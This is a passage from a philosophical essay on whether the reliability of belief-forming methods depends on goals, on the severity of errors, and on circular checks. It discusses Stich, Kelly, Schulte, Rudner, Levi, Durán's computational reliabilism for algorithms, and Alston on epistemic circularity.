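Kornblith objects that Stich's proposal leads to relativism, because people who value different things will get different standards and nobody can adjudicate between them. He also thinks Stich is no longer talking about epistemic justification. Someone might be happier believing, against the evidence, that they are the most popular person in the neighbourhood, but that wouldn't make the belief justified. McGrath doubts that this second objection would trouble Stich, who could agree that his standard isn't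 epistemic and still recommend it as the better one to live by.

Other instrumentalists gave truth a larger role. Richard Foley, in *The Theory of Epistemic Rationality* (1987), tied rational belief to the goal of now having true beliefs and now avoiding false ones. The word "now" means that a belief's later benefits don't count towards its rationality. A nervous student who believes without evidence that she will pass might study better and end the year with many more true beliefs, but few people would call her original belief justified. Foley judges a belief by whether the person would conclude, after careful reflection, that it serves the goal at the moment they hold it.

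Larry Laudan, a philosopher of science, treated methodological rules as conditional advice of the form "if you want *y*, do *x*". He thought the history of science could test such advice by showing how often scientists who did *x* achieved *y*. He considered truth a poor goal for science because scientists can't tell when they have reached it, and he measured progress by the problems that theories solve.

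Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout, in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment* (2005), argued that good reasoning means using reliable strategies efficiently on significant problems. Suppose methods D and E each answer 1,000 questions, of which 100 are significant. D gets 98% of the trivial questions right but only 60% of the significant ones, while E gets 85% of the trivial ones right and 95% of the significant ones. D gives 942 correct answers and E gives 860, yet most people would prefer E.

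This example can also be described in terms of range, although it seems to support goal-dependence. E is less reliable than D over all 1,000 questions but more reliable over the 100 significant ones. Someone has to decide which questions are significant, and Bishop and Trout based that decision on the reasons a person has for working on a problem. Once the significant questions have been chosen, anyone can count the correct answers.

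### Deriving methods from goals

Schulte (2001), in *Means-Ends Epistemology*, gave a mathematical form to conditional advice like Laudan's. In his model, an inquirer receives an endless sequence of observations and must choose between rival hypotheses after each one. Background knowledge limits which sequences are possible. A method converges on a sequence if, from some point on, it always gives the right answer.

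The basic standard requires a method to converge to the truth on every possible sequence of observations. Schulte calls this "reliability", but it isn't a success rate, since a method could meet the standard and still be wrong for the first million observations. Hans Reichenbach had used a similar standard to defend a rule for estimating long-run frequencies, and critics had objected that such a standard permits any behaviour in the short run. Schulte addressed this by adding goals, such as reaching the truth quickly and changing one's mind as few times as possible.

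Suppose physicists run one experiment after another to find out whether a certain particle exists. If it exists, one of the experiments will eventually detect it, and there are no false detections. The table compares four rules the physicists could follow until they detect the particle. A rule is "as fast as possible" if no other convergent rule is sometimes faster and never slower.

| Rule before any detection | Always converges? | As fast as possible? | Most changes of mind |
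|---|---|---|---|
| Say that the particle doesn't exist | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Say that it exists for ten failed experiments, then that it doesn't | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Give no answer for ten failed experiments, then say that it doesn't exist | Yes | No | 1 |
| Always say that it exists | No | – | 0 |

The first rule is a version of Occam's razor, the advice not to assume more things than necessary. Schulte proves that it is the only rule the physicists could adopt that always converges, does so as fast as possible, and keeps the maximum number of mind changes as low as a convergent rule can.

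With Kevin Kelly, he proved a similar result about emeralds. Suppose either that all emeralds are green or that the ones people examine will switch from green to blue at some unknown point. People who have seen only green emeralds could predict that all are green, or that the hundredth and all later ones will be blue. If they make the second prediction, they may have to change their minds twice, first if the hundredth emerald is green and again if a later one is blue. If they predict that all emeralds are green, they never have to change their minds more than once.

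Goals can also conflict. If the switch to blue could happen only at the hundredth emerald, people who wait for that emerald before answering will never have to change their minds, but those who want the answer sooner must guess and may have to change theirs once. Schulte says that an inquirer who cares about both speed and stability has to strike a "subjective balance".

Trying to avoid changes of mind one at a time can even prevent convergence. Schulte describes researchers who believe that some computer program can match human intelligence and have tried several programs without success. If they try one more before giving up, they might avoid changing their minds. But the same reasoning applies after every failure, so if they keep following it and no such program exists, they will never reach the right answer.

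Limiting the number of errors is harder than limiting the number of changes of mind. A convergent method can guarantee a limit on errors only if the evidence is certain to settle the question conclusively at some point. The physicists' evidence may never do so, because no finite number of failed experiments proves that the particle doesn't exist.

Schulte accepts that these results are good advice only for people with the relevant goals. In his proofs, "correct" need not mean "true" and can mean any fixed relation between hypotheses and observations, such as agreement with everything that anyone will ever observe. Instrumentalists can therefore welcome the theorems. But whatever one's goals are, one rule may need two changes of mind where another needs at most one, and even a person who doesn't mind changing their mind can check the proof.

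### Reasons to believe without a goal

Thomas Kelly's *Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality* (2003) contains the best-known objection to instrumentalism. Kelly describes epistemic rationality as believing what one's evidence strongly supports and not believing what it makes improbable. A seminar handout by the philosopher Selim Berker, *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011), reconstructs the objection, which has roughly these steps:

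1. If instrumentalism is true, evidence gives a person a reason to believe something only if they have a goal that a true belief about it would serve.
2. For every person, there are many propositions about which they have no such goal.
3. Evidence can still give the person reasons to believe those propositions.
4. Instrumentalism is therefore false.

The first premise follows from what instrumentalism means. Kelly supports the second with examples from his own life. He has no goal of believing the truth about whether Bertrand Russell was right-handed, whether the American politician Hubert Humphrey was an only child, or whether a certain street in Bakersfield, California, is one-way. He would also rather not know the ending of a film he hasn't seen. The third premise relies on how we ordinarily treat evidence. If a stranger on a bus reveals the film's ending, Kelly has a reason to believe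 it, even if he wishes he hadn't heard it.

An instrumentalist could reply that Kelly does want the truth about the ending but wants to enjoy the film more. That may explain the film case, but Kelly has no stronger desire that could be outweighing an interest in Humphrey's siblings. An instrumentalist could also reply that learning a trivial truth may help someone find an important one. Sometimes it does, but Kelly insists that some trivial truths wouldn't help him achieve any of his goals.

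A third reply is that belief aims at truth, so anyone who forms a belief about Humphrey acquires the aim of getting it right. Kelly answers by analogy that the aim of a heart is to pump blood, but having a heart doesn't by itself give him the aim of having one that pumps blood. The reply also doesn't cover people who have evidence about Humphrey but haven't yet formed a belief.

Instrumentalists can also appeal to rules. Lockard, in *Epistemic instrumentalism*, broadly agrees with Kelly's criticism but argues that he overlooks a difference between two forms of the view. In the "intellectualist" form, a belief is rational if the person reaches it by following rules that promote epistemic ends such as believing truths, whereas the pragmatist form also allows other ends. A standing goal of having true beliefs could support the rule "follow the evidence", which would then apply to Humphrey too.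 This explains why a sensible person wouldn't ask whether a subject mattered to them each time they met evidence about it. It doesn't fully answer Kelly, because the person would lose nothing by making an exception for a truth that serves none of their goals, yet the evidence would still support that truth.

Widening the goal creates another difficulty, which Berker's handout takes from the philosopher Stephen Grimm. If only truths that interest us are valuable, it should be inappropriate to criticise a careless belief about a trivial matter, such as how many specks of dust are on a desk. If all truths are valuable, so is the truth about the dust, which Grimm finds deeply implausible. His solution is that we owe it to other people to form our beliefs carefully, because they may need information that is useless to us. Berker objects that this would also oblige us not to crumple a scrap of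 paper in case somebody needs a smooth one.

The reply most relevant to the reliability of methods is that a person needn't have the goal. An observer can ask how well someone's way of forming beliefs promotes truth, just as a locksmith can judge a burglar's technique without wanting the burglary to succeed. Kelly responds that this gives up instrumentalism, since what is instrumentally rational for a person depends on the goals they actually have. Grimm adds that when we call a belief unjustified, we criticise the person for holding it, which goes beyond rating their technique. Both points may be right about justification, but we can say that a method is 81% accurate without criticising anyone, and doing so requires only the locksmith's kind of assessment.

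### Does every goal need true beliefs?

Kornblith tries to make instrumentalism universal without assuming that everyone wants truth. He argues that people decide what to do by estimating the advantages and disadvantages of their options, and that they need true beliefs to estimate them well. Anyone who values anything therefore has a practical reason to want a cognitive system that produces truths.

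One of his examples is a person who wants only happiness and has to choose between two toasters. A system that produces whichever belief is most pleasant might lead them to believe that the toaster they already like the look of is better. If it isn't, they will have a worse toaster and be less happy. So even someone who doesn't care about truth needs to know which toaster will make them happier.

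McGrath objects that a person might do best with a mixed system, one that produces true beliefs about toasters, oncoming cars and steep drops but useful false beliefs about politics, religion or the person's own merits. Kornblith had assumed that a system designed for happiness would produce mostly false beliefs, but a defender of Stich need not accept that.

Suppose a mixed system answers 950 practical questions correctly and gives comforting falsehoods in answer to 50 others. A second system answers those 50 correctly but gets 20 of the practical questions wrong, including a few about whether a car is coming. The second system is more reliable (98% against 95%), but the mixed one may well give its owner a better life. Kornblith's argument therefore shows that everyone needs many true beliefs, but not that the more reliable of two systems is always the better one to have.

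A weakness of the mixed system is that it has to be right about which falsehoods are harmless. A flattering belief about one's driving, for example, can quickly have practical consequences. The system's owner can't easily check which falsehoods are harmless, because comparing the comforting beliefs with the truth might stop them from being comforting. Evolution or tradition might still have sorted the harmless falsehoods from the dangerous ones without anyone checking, but that sorting could become outdated if circumstances change.

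McGrath also separates two questions that Kornblith treats as one. The first is why people should care about having beliefs that meet epistemic standards. The second is how a particular piece of evidence gives someone a reason to believe a particular proposition. McGrath thinks Kornblith partly answers the first but is less helpful with the second, which is the question behind Thomas Kelly's objection. The first question matters more for choosing a method. People usually have to choose a method before they know which of its answers they will need, so the fact that a few truths about Humphrey are useless is a weak reason to want a less reliable method.

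### Can anyone assess truth without a purpose?

*Outline of Metarationality*, posted by late 2018 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, makes a more radical argument for goal-dependence. It argues that we can't reliably know which criterion to use to tell truth from falsehood, so we must choose one on some basis other than truth. The post proposes choosing the criterion by its usefulness to some purpose, which it calls *telos* (Greek for "end"). On this view, rationality matters because experience shows that it helps us predict the world, but a story's appeal may sometimes be a better guide for creating the world we want.

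One commenter answered that people assess the criterion of truth all the time, by making predictions that come true and carrying out plans based on them. These assessments aren't perfectly certain, but neither are assessments of whether a belief serves a purpose. Another commenter asked whether *telos* replaces one question with another that is no easier, since knowing what is useful requires knowing about reality.

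A defender of the post replied that observations can't settle a dispute without a model for interpreting them. Suppose a man performs a rain dance on ten days and counts it as a success that it rains on seven of them. A sceptic says it rains on seven days in ten during the rainy season anyway. The dancer answers that his people dance every day in that season, and that their dancing causes the rain.

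Both of them accept that it rained on seven days out of ten, but they disagree about how often it would have rained without the dance. They could test this by tossing a coin each morning and dancing only on heads. The dancer might find an excuse to reject the result, but if he wants rain for his crops, he still needs to know whether dancing brings it.

Another commenter pointed out that a principle can be true even if nobody has an argument for it that would convince everyone. If the world is orderly enough for experiments to work, experiments track the truth, whether or not the experimenter can defend them against every sceptic. The defender accepted this distinction and argued that people should keep testing alternative justifications for the principles they rely on.

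The post also concedes that truth is often so useful that rational methods serve our purposes far better than almost anything else. The rest of its argument moves too quickly from the claim that we can't be certain of a criterion to the claim that we must choose it for its usefulness. "This criterion serves my purpose" is itself a claim about the world, and anyone who relies on it is treating it as true. Replacing truth with purpose also doesn't avoid the further problem of whether we can ever test our most basic criteria without circularity.

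### Reliability without truth

Paul Churchland, a philosopher who drew heavily on neuroscience, tried to remove truth from the definition of reliability. In *Neurophilosophy at Work* (2007), he argued that much of what we call knowledge is skill. A dog can know how to swim without believing any propositions about water. Churchland therefore wanted a measure of success that applied directly to brains and neural networks.

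Churchland called his standard representational success and modeled it on a street map, which is a good guide because distances on it match distances between real places. A trained neural network turns each input into a pattern of activity, and some patterns are closer together than others. In Churchland's account, a network represents the world successfully when the distances between its patterns match real similarities between things. He counts a process as reliable if it generally produces patterns that represent the world successfully.

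Guarini, Chauvin and Gorman tested this idea in 2011 with small networks that classified photographs of faces as male or female. They split 89 usable photographs into sets of 44 and 45, trained one network on each set, and tested it on the other. Both networks classified about 89% of the new faces correctly, but they grouped the faces differently internally. Two networks trained on all 89 photographs could also have different internal groupings and still classify every photograph correctly.

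It seems natural to call two networks equally reliable if they classify faces equally well, whatever happens inside them. Guarini and colleagues add that whether two patterns count as similar depends on how one measures the distance between them, so two faces might be close on one measure and far apart on another. For faces, unlike streets, there is no obvious reason to prefer either measure. They conclude that Churchland confused reliability with what explains it. A map's reliability consists in getting people to the right place, and the match between its distances and the real ones may explain why it does.

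Their objection preserves part of what Churchland wanted. We can count the networks' successes even if they have no beliefs, just as we can judge a dog's swimming by whether it stays afloat. But counting successes still requires a standard of correctness. For the photographs, that standard is whether each label matches the person in the picture, which is close to the ordinary idea of truth.

### What goals can and cannot change

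We can use Stich's standard to test how far the evaluation of reasoning depends on a person's goals. Suppose Smith values only time with his grandchildren, and someone wants to know which of two ways of reasoning would give him more of it. The answer depends on Smith's goal in the sense that a different goal would raise a different question. But a researcher who doesn't share Smith's goal could trace the effects of both ways of reasoning and should reach the same answer as Smith.

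*Arguments Should Be Decisive Criticisms*, another LessWrong post, argues that we should evaluate an idea only together with a purpose and a context. Going to a burger restaurant is a good idea for someone who wants lunch but a bad one for someone who wants a gluten-free lunch. Here too, the purpose determines whether gluten matters but doesn't change whether the bun contains it.

An instrumentalist can therefore accept a limited form of goal-independence, in which people's goals help determine the questions and the standard but don't affect how often the method meets that standard. The two sides still disagree about whether there is any special reason to use truth as the standard when nobody has chosen one.

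The best practical argument for truth as a standard is that true answers are useful to people with different goals. A correct weather forecast can help a farmer, a sailor and a couple planning an outdoor wedding, whereas a belief that comforts Smith may do nothing for Jones. Truth is therefore a good standard for any method whose answers many people will use. But it doesn't follow that Smith is making a mistake if he prefers a less reliable method for beliefs that affect nobody else.

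## Should the severity of errors count towards reliability?

Two methods can make the same number of errors even though one method's errors are much worse. So far, severity has mattered only through the user's cost ratio, which affects the choice between methods but not their success rates. Some philosophers think severity matters before that choice. Some of them argue that researchers can't accept any result without considering how bad a mistake would be, and others argue that a few outrageous errors make a method unreliable, however rare those errors are.

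### The argument from inductive risk

In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas describes how philosophers once tried to keep values out of science. They separated the discovery of a hypothesis from its justification, which they said should rest on reason and evidence alone. They could then admit that a scientist's values affect which problems she studies, while denying that values have any place in testing the answers.

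Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that values enter the testing too. Scientists have to accept or reject hypotheses as part of their job, but evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so they have to decide whether the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, using Carl Hempel's term for the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

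The argument is easiest to see in statistics. *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* describes a hypothetical experiment with 200 rats. Researchers expose 100 of them to dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and 25 of these develop liver tumours, compared with 15 of the 100 unexposed rats. If dioxin were harmless, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time. Researchers who use a 5% significance level will therefore reject the hypothesis that dioxin is harmless, which carries a greater risk of needless regulation of industry. Those who use a 1% level won't reject it, and so run a greater risk of leaving the public unprotected.

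Rudner argued that accepting a hypothesis commits a scientist to some answer about how improbable an error must be, even if she never consciously weighs the harm it could do. He wondered whether the Manhattan Project physicists had ever asked themselves how improbable an uncontrollable chain reaction had to be before they set off the first atomic bomb. He concluded that scientists are more objective when they state these value judgments precisely than when they ignore them.

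### Reporting a probability instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgment, and inferred that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. Suppose a scientist has tested a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and found no active virus. A doctor might use the batch on children, and a vet might use it on pet monkeys. The evidence could be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so the scientist may serve the doctor badly by accepting the hypothesis that the batch is safe, or the vet badly by rejecting it. Adopting the strictest standard doesn't help, because it is too strict for every less demanding use. A law of physics has so many uses that there is no single answer to how serious an error about it would be.

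Jeffrey proposed that the scientist give the doctor and the vet the same probability and let each of them decide what to do. *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* defends the view of the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who applies similar advice to earthquakes. Seismologists who think there is a 95% chance that no major earthquake will strike should tell residents to leave if being at home in an earthquake would be at least 20 times as bad as evacuating for nothing, rather than announce that it is safe to stay. An Italian court sentenced several experts to six years in prison for reassuring the public before the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, although a higher court later acquitted all but one.

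Rudner had anticipated the proposal. He argued that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has a probability of 95% has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is 95%. She must have decided that her evidence for this figure was strong enough, which again requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his account doesn't look much like real science, since textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving them a probability.

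Douglas thinks Jeffrey's answer leads to a regress in which the scientist needs a probability for her probability, then a probability for that, and so on. According to *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, the regress stops quickly in practice. In the rat experiment, the result depends on an assumption about how the tumour rates are distributed and on whether pathologists classified the tissue samples correctly. The researchers can assign a probability to each of these, if only informally, and then they have no further probabilities to assign.

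The tissue samples raise a harder problem because, as Douglas points out, pathologists must classify borderline samples as cancerous or not, and their choices favour either the public or industry. Suppose 5 of the 25 tumours in the exposed rats were borderline. If the pathologist calls all five harmless, the comparison becomes 20 against 15, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 18% of the time instead of 4%. A judgment about which mistake is worse could therefore change the number that Jeffrey's scientist reports. The best reply is to report the result with all the borderline samples counted as cancerous and with none, so readers can see how much depends on them.

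Reporting a range makes the report less definite, and someone still has to decide how wide to make it. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, tries to complete Rudner's rejoinder by appealing to the difference between private and public decisions. A scientist may hold a vague opinion privately, but when an adviser publishes a figure, other people will act on it and may blame her for it. This is a good reason to think that advisers make value judgments when they choose what to publish, but it doesn't show that the severity of a mistake affects how probable the hypothesis is.

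### Mistakes for someone who wants only the truth

Jeffrey kept values out of science by giving up the idea that scientists accept hypotheses. In *Must the scientist make value judgements?* (1984), an essay from 1960, Isaac Levi argued instead that scientists can and should accept hypotheses without letting their own preferences and values affect their conclusions.

*How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* explains that Levi thought this was possible because he distinguished deciding what to believe from deciding how to act. Someone deciding whether to inject a child with a vaccine has to consider the child's safety, but someone who only wants to know whether the vaccine contains live virus is seeking "the truth and nothing but the truth". They have no preference about which hypothesis turns out to be true, and don't regard one false belief as a more serious error than another.

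Statistical tests seem to make this impossible, because reducing the risk of rejecting a true hypothesis increases the risk of accepting a false one. Levi proposed suspending judgment when the evidence isn't strong enough to reject the hypothesis. A researcher who suspends judgment on a false hypothesis fails to learn something but doesn't form a false belief. She must still choose a significance level, which Levi treated as a measure of how cautiously she seeks the truth. A cautious person may want stronger evidence on every subject, whether or not anyone's health depends on it.

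The philosopher Torsten Wilholt called this picture of pure inquiry exaggerated and unrealistic. Researchers have reasons besides truth to fear some errors more than others. If physicists mistakenly announce a new particle, for example, their colleagues may waste years investigating its properties. *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* replies that such practical considerations needn't be moral or political values. This seems right for particle physics but harder to maintain for dioxin. A toxicologist who suspends judgment knows that she may leave a regulator with no grounds to act. Levi can answer that the regulator is free to act on a suspicion the toxicologist doesn't yet believe.

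### Justifying an output without seeing how it arose

The same dispute has arisen over algorithms, which often produce conclusions that no scientist has worked through. Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, called a process epistemically opaque to anyone who doesn't know everything about it that affects whether its results are justified. Nobody can examine every step of a large computation the way a mathematician can examine each step of a proof.

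One response is to make the algorithm more transparent, for example by showing which of a patient's symptoms led it to predict flu. Another is computational reliabilism, which applies Goldman's account of justified belief to algorithms. The philosopher Juan Durán defends it in *Beyond transparency*. He argues that people can use three kinds of reliability indicator to support the claim that an algorithm is reliable, without seeing its inner workings.

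Technical indicators concern how well engineers have built, tested and maintained the algorithm. They include its error rate and its performance on unfamiliar data. Engineers might compare a predicted course of disease with the records of earlier patients, or check that a technique has worked well in other programs. Past failures also count, such as those of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses because of software its makers hadn't tested thoroughly.

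Scientific indicators concern whether the algorithm makes good use of established concepts, theories and expert knowledge. Durán's main example is a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It achieved an AUC of 0.954 on a collection of more than 1,850 identity photographs. Durán considers it unreliable anyway, because it has no connection to any social, psychological or legal account of crime. A simpler diagnosis is that the score measured how well the network matched the labels in one collection of photographs, which doesn't show that it can detect criminality.

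Social indicators concern how scientists and the public examine the algorithm through debate, replication and clinical trials. Durán doesn't think any single indicator guarantees reliability, and he accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs came close to the best judgment of local doctors.

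### Rare but egregious errors

In a 2020 talk, Humphreys argued that a high success rate isn't enough for an algorithm to be a source of knowledge. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, reconstructs his argument. Suppose a face-recognition program has made 10,000 identifications, 20 of them wrong. One further mistake lowers its success rate from 99.80% to 99.79%, which nobody would normally notice. But if that mistake is egregious enough, Humphreys thinks we should stop calling the program reliable. He called such mistakes "statistically insignificant but serious errors".

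His reason was that serious errors can undermine our belief that someone "truly knows what they are talking about". If a geography teacher answers hundreds of questions correctly and then places Paris in Brazil, her students may reasonably wonder whether she understood any of her other answers or had only memorised them.

The example is persuasive because the absurd answer is evidence about how the teacher reaches her other answers. But mild errors can be equally revealing. Durán recalls a well-known program that told huskies from wolves by checking for snow in the background. Calling a husky a wolf is a mild error, but learning why the program did so would undermine confidence in it. Conversely, a passing hardware fault might produce a ridiculous answer without revealing anything about how the program usually works. An error matters for what it reveals about other cases, and its severity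 is only a rough guide to that.

Durán also discusses the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after its launch in 1996. Its guidance software tried to store a number for the rocket's horizontal velocity in a space too small for it. Engineers had taken the software from the Ariane 4, which flew differently, without properly checking that it suited the new rocket. Durán treats the crash as statistically insignificant, because the software had worked on the Ariane 4 and in the tests for the Ariane 5. But this was the Ariane 5's first flight, so the software had failed on its only actual flight in that rocket. The engineers had relied on a success rate from the wrong range of cases, which would have been a mistake even if the failure had been harmless.

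### Durán's reply

Durán accepts that Humphreys has found a real problem for computational reliabilism. He looks for conditions under which people may go on trusting an algorithm after an egregious error, rather than trying to show that such errors never happen.

He begins with random errors, such as a rare miscalculation that depends on the timing of several processes. An egregious error of this kind may be bad luck, like a good student's wrong guess in an exam. To find out, people should run the algorithm at least twice under similar conditions. If independent runs produce the same egregious error, bad luck is very unlikely to be the cause, and people should look for a systematic fault.

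An error that recurs when the method is run again is strong evidence of a fault, but one that doesn't recur is only weak evidence that there is none. A fault that affects one run in ten has a 90% chance of not appearing in a second run. Some failures also can't be repeated safely, as a reviewer of Durán's paper pointed out about the Ariane 5. Durán replies that such a case needs a better indicator, one that accounts for whether the guidance system can handle numbers of the size it will encounter.

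For systematic errors, Durán traces the problem to a reliability indicator that is inadequate, incorrect or missing, and gives a different remedy for each.

An inadequate indicator supports an algorithm only in some circumstances. A face-recognition program may pass every test on uncovered faces but misidentify people in surgical masks. Durán advises suspending trust in the program while people are wearing masks, and resuming it when they take them off or when engineers have extended the program to covered faces. We treat our eyesight the same way when fog makes it hard to recognise a barn.

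An incorrect indicator never supported the algorithm. People may rely on an indicator only while they have no better one that would undermine their belief in the output. Theories of crime undermine the use of facial measurements in Wu and Zhang's network, so anyone who knows those theories should stop believing the network's verdicts.

A missing indicator is harder to deal with because people don't know what they have overlooked. NarxCare, a program that estimates patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman named Kathryn because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. Durán recommends giving extra weight to social indicators in such cases. He says doctors and researchers should check alarming outputs against other evidence, such as the patient's medical history, and may override earlier judgments about whether the program is reliable. He doesn't want them to check every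 output, because that would defeat the purpose of using the program.

These remedies are sensible, but most of them don't concern how often the algorithm is right. The rule about masks restricts the range of cases, and the rule about better indicators is about when people should revise an opinion. Durán acknowledges this by describing the problem as one about our attitude towards an algorithm's reliability. The remedy for missing indicators is the least convincing if people use it to defend a program's reputation, because doctors' approval can't make NarxCare accurate.

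Durán's final objection is that no theory of knowledge can provide what Humphreys's standard requires, since every algorithm makes errors and some will be serious. He also doubts that an error that is serious in one context is serious in every context. For example, BenevolentAI, a system for discovering drugs, identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. The drug helped many patients, but it can make people with weak immune systems more vulnerable to other viruses. Durán thinks the system remains reliable for everyone else. A defender of Humphreys could reply that the error in this example isn't very egregious, and that Durán leaves it to the relevant community to recognise egregious errors.

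### The person who reads the output

An algorithm's output becomes a belief only when someone reads it. In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue that computational reliabilism has paid too little attention to that person. They worked on KIARA, a project to develop robots that help emergency services explore dangerous places. When the robot's screen shows "door, 100%", an inexperienced operator may conclude that there is certainly a door ahead. An engineer who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The reliability of the belief-forming process can therefore depend on who reads the output.

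The robot also maps radiation, but currently only radiation from solid objects. A police officer who doesn't know this might enter a contaminated laboratory because the map shows nothing there. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that we should measure how often the officer and the robot together arrive at true beliefs. They distinguish this "human-computer reliability" from "computer reliability", which engineers can measure by ordinary methods such as counting correct classifications.

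Their second claim is that the success rate needed to call a process reliable should rise with the ethical stakes. They base it on pragmatic encroachment, the controversial idea that whether a person knows something can depend on what would happen if they were wrong. In the standard example, you remember that your bank opens on Saturdays, so you decide to deposit a cheque tomorrow instead of queuing today. If a delay would cost you only a small fine, it seems natural to say that you know the bank will be open, but if a delay would be disastrous, it seems that you don't know and ought to check.

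Even if this is right about knowledge, the success rate doesn't depend on the stakes. The radiation map is no less accurate when more lives depend on it. The stakes instead change the minimum accuracy we require before calling it "reliable" without qualification. Schmidt and Blatt can accept this, since they present their claim as one about where to set the threshold.

Users often find it too difficult to set a threshold and check whether a system meets it. Schmidt and Blatt therefore want independent certifiers to work with users to assess systems. Developers would give the certifiers a "construction model", which lists the main components and design choices, the problems the developers foresee and what they have done about them. This reintroduces some of the transparency that computational reliabilism was meant to do without, but an outsider who knows nothing about a system's design will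 struggle to guess where it might make serious errors.

### Two diagnostic systems

Suppose a clinic is choosing between two systems, F and G, that diagnose skin conditions from photographs. Each has misdiagnosed 20 of the 1,000 photographs it examined, an error rate of 2%. When F is wrong, it names a condition that looks very similar to the real one. G's errors are absurd. For example, in July it diagnosed frostbite in a patient with mild eczema.

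"Severity" can mean either how far an answer is from the truth or how much harm it does. Humphreys was mainly concerned with the first, and Rudner with the second. An absurd answer isn't always dangerous, since most doctors would dismiss the frostbite diagnosis. F's near misses might include confusing two kinds of eczema that need the same cream, but they might also include mistaking an early melanoma for a harmless mole.

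Someone who shared Levi's interest in truth alone would treat the two systems alike, since each has given 20 false answers. Rudner would say that whether a 2% error rate is acceptable depends on the harm the errors could cause, so a clinic that fears missed melanomas might reject F and accept G. Jeffrey would want the testers to publish, along with the 2%, how probable melanoma is after the answer "harmless mole", so that a doctor can decide whether to order a biopsy. Douglas would add that F's error rate is open to question because it depends on how experts classified the borderline photographs, whereas few experts would disagree about G's errors.

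Humphreys would probably stop calling G reliable but keep trusting F. Durán would first run G on the 20 photographs again and look for a cause. If all 20 had a blue tint from one faulty camera, he would stop using G on that camera's photographs and keep using it on the rest.

Schmidt and Blatt would ask who reads the answers. Suppose a dermatologist reviews every diagnosis and catches 18 of G's absurd errors but only 5 of F's near misses. With the dermatologist's review, G's errors fall to 2 in 1,000 and F's to 15. If the clinic lets software book treatments automatically, both systems' errors stay at 20 in 1,000. The system whose errors are more absurd may therefore be more reliable when a competent person checks its answers.

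Most of this disagreement is about the decision to rely on F or G. Everyone could accept that both are right 98% of the time and still disagree about whether 98% is enough, who should decide, and what else the clinic needs to know. Only Humphreys' position implies that G is less reliable than F because of the kind of errors it makes.

The best argument for his position comes from measuring instruments. Two thermometers might each be wrong 2% of the time, one by half a degree and the other by 40 degrees. Most people would call the second less reliable, and they could justify this without mentioning anyone's goals, because its average error is 80 times as large. Counting answers only as right or wrong loses that information. So for temperatures, the size of an error can be part of the standard of correctness.

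Diagnoses don't have such a natural scale. One could measure the distance between two diseases by how similar they look, whether they have the same cause or whether they need the same treatment, and these measures would rank F's and G's errors differently. The clinic would have to choose a measure, probably based on why it wanted a diagnosis. It would learn more from a list of each system's errors than from a single score combining their number and severity.

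The list might also help the clinic predict future errors. F's mistakes occur where conditions look alike, so the clinic can expect more of them when it sees more borderline cases. If nobody can explain G's mistakes, the clinic can't tell which patients they will affect or whether a new camera will make them more common. So it has less reason to expect G's error rate to stay at 2%, even though the two systems have done equally well so far.

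## Can a method be shown reliable without already trusting it?

The clinic could count F's 20 errors only because it had correct diagnoses to compare F's with. It might have got these from biopsies, but reading a biopsy is a decision method too, and the clinic needs some reason to trust it. If the reason is that biopsy results usually match how patients later fare, the clinic has to trust the patients' records. A sceptic will ask whether this chain of checks ever ends.

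### The problem of the criterion

The Pyrrhonists, a school of ancient Greek sceptics, used this question to argue against knowledge in general. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* gives a modern version with two premises:

1. We can know that a belief from some source is true only if we first know that the source is reliable.
2. We can know that a source is reliable only if we first know that some beliefs from it are true.

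Together, these premises imply that we can never know which sources are reliable. The second premise lets us check one source's beliefs against another source, but the first then requires us to know that the other source is reliable. Because we have only a limited number of sources, we eventually return to one we have already used. Philosophers call this the problem of the criterion.

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm distinguished two responses. "Particularists" reject the first premise. They start with truths they think they know, such as that they have hands, and judge methods by whether they produce such truths. "Methodists" start with a method and accept whatever results it gives.

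Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, rejected the second premise by treating the reliability of our faculties as self-evident. But human eyesight might have been unreliable, so it is hard to see how anyone could know that it is reliable just by thinking about it. Reid credited this knowledge to a faculty of common sense, but then how could anyone know that common sense is reliable? Reid himself compared using reason to defend reason to asking a man whether he is honest.

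### Testing perception with perception

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asked how anyone could show that perception is reliable. Suppose Smith believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. A friend can check by looking, but the friend is using perception too. A camera doesn't avoid the problem, because someone has to look at the photograph. Even if ecologists could use a theory to work out where every goldfinch must be, they would have based the theory on observations.

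Indirect arguments for the reliability of perception have the same difficulty. Perception seems to let us predict and control events, and different observers usually agree. But we look to find out whether a prediction came true, and we listen to other people to find out whether they agree with us.

Alston called a source of belief "basic" if any otherwise convincing argument for its reliability has to use premises from that source. He thought perception, memory, introspection and reasoning were plausibly all basic. He didn't claim to have proved this, and he left open whether an argument from pure reason, like the one Descartes attempted, might show that perception is reliable.

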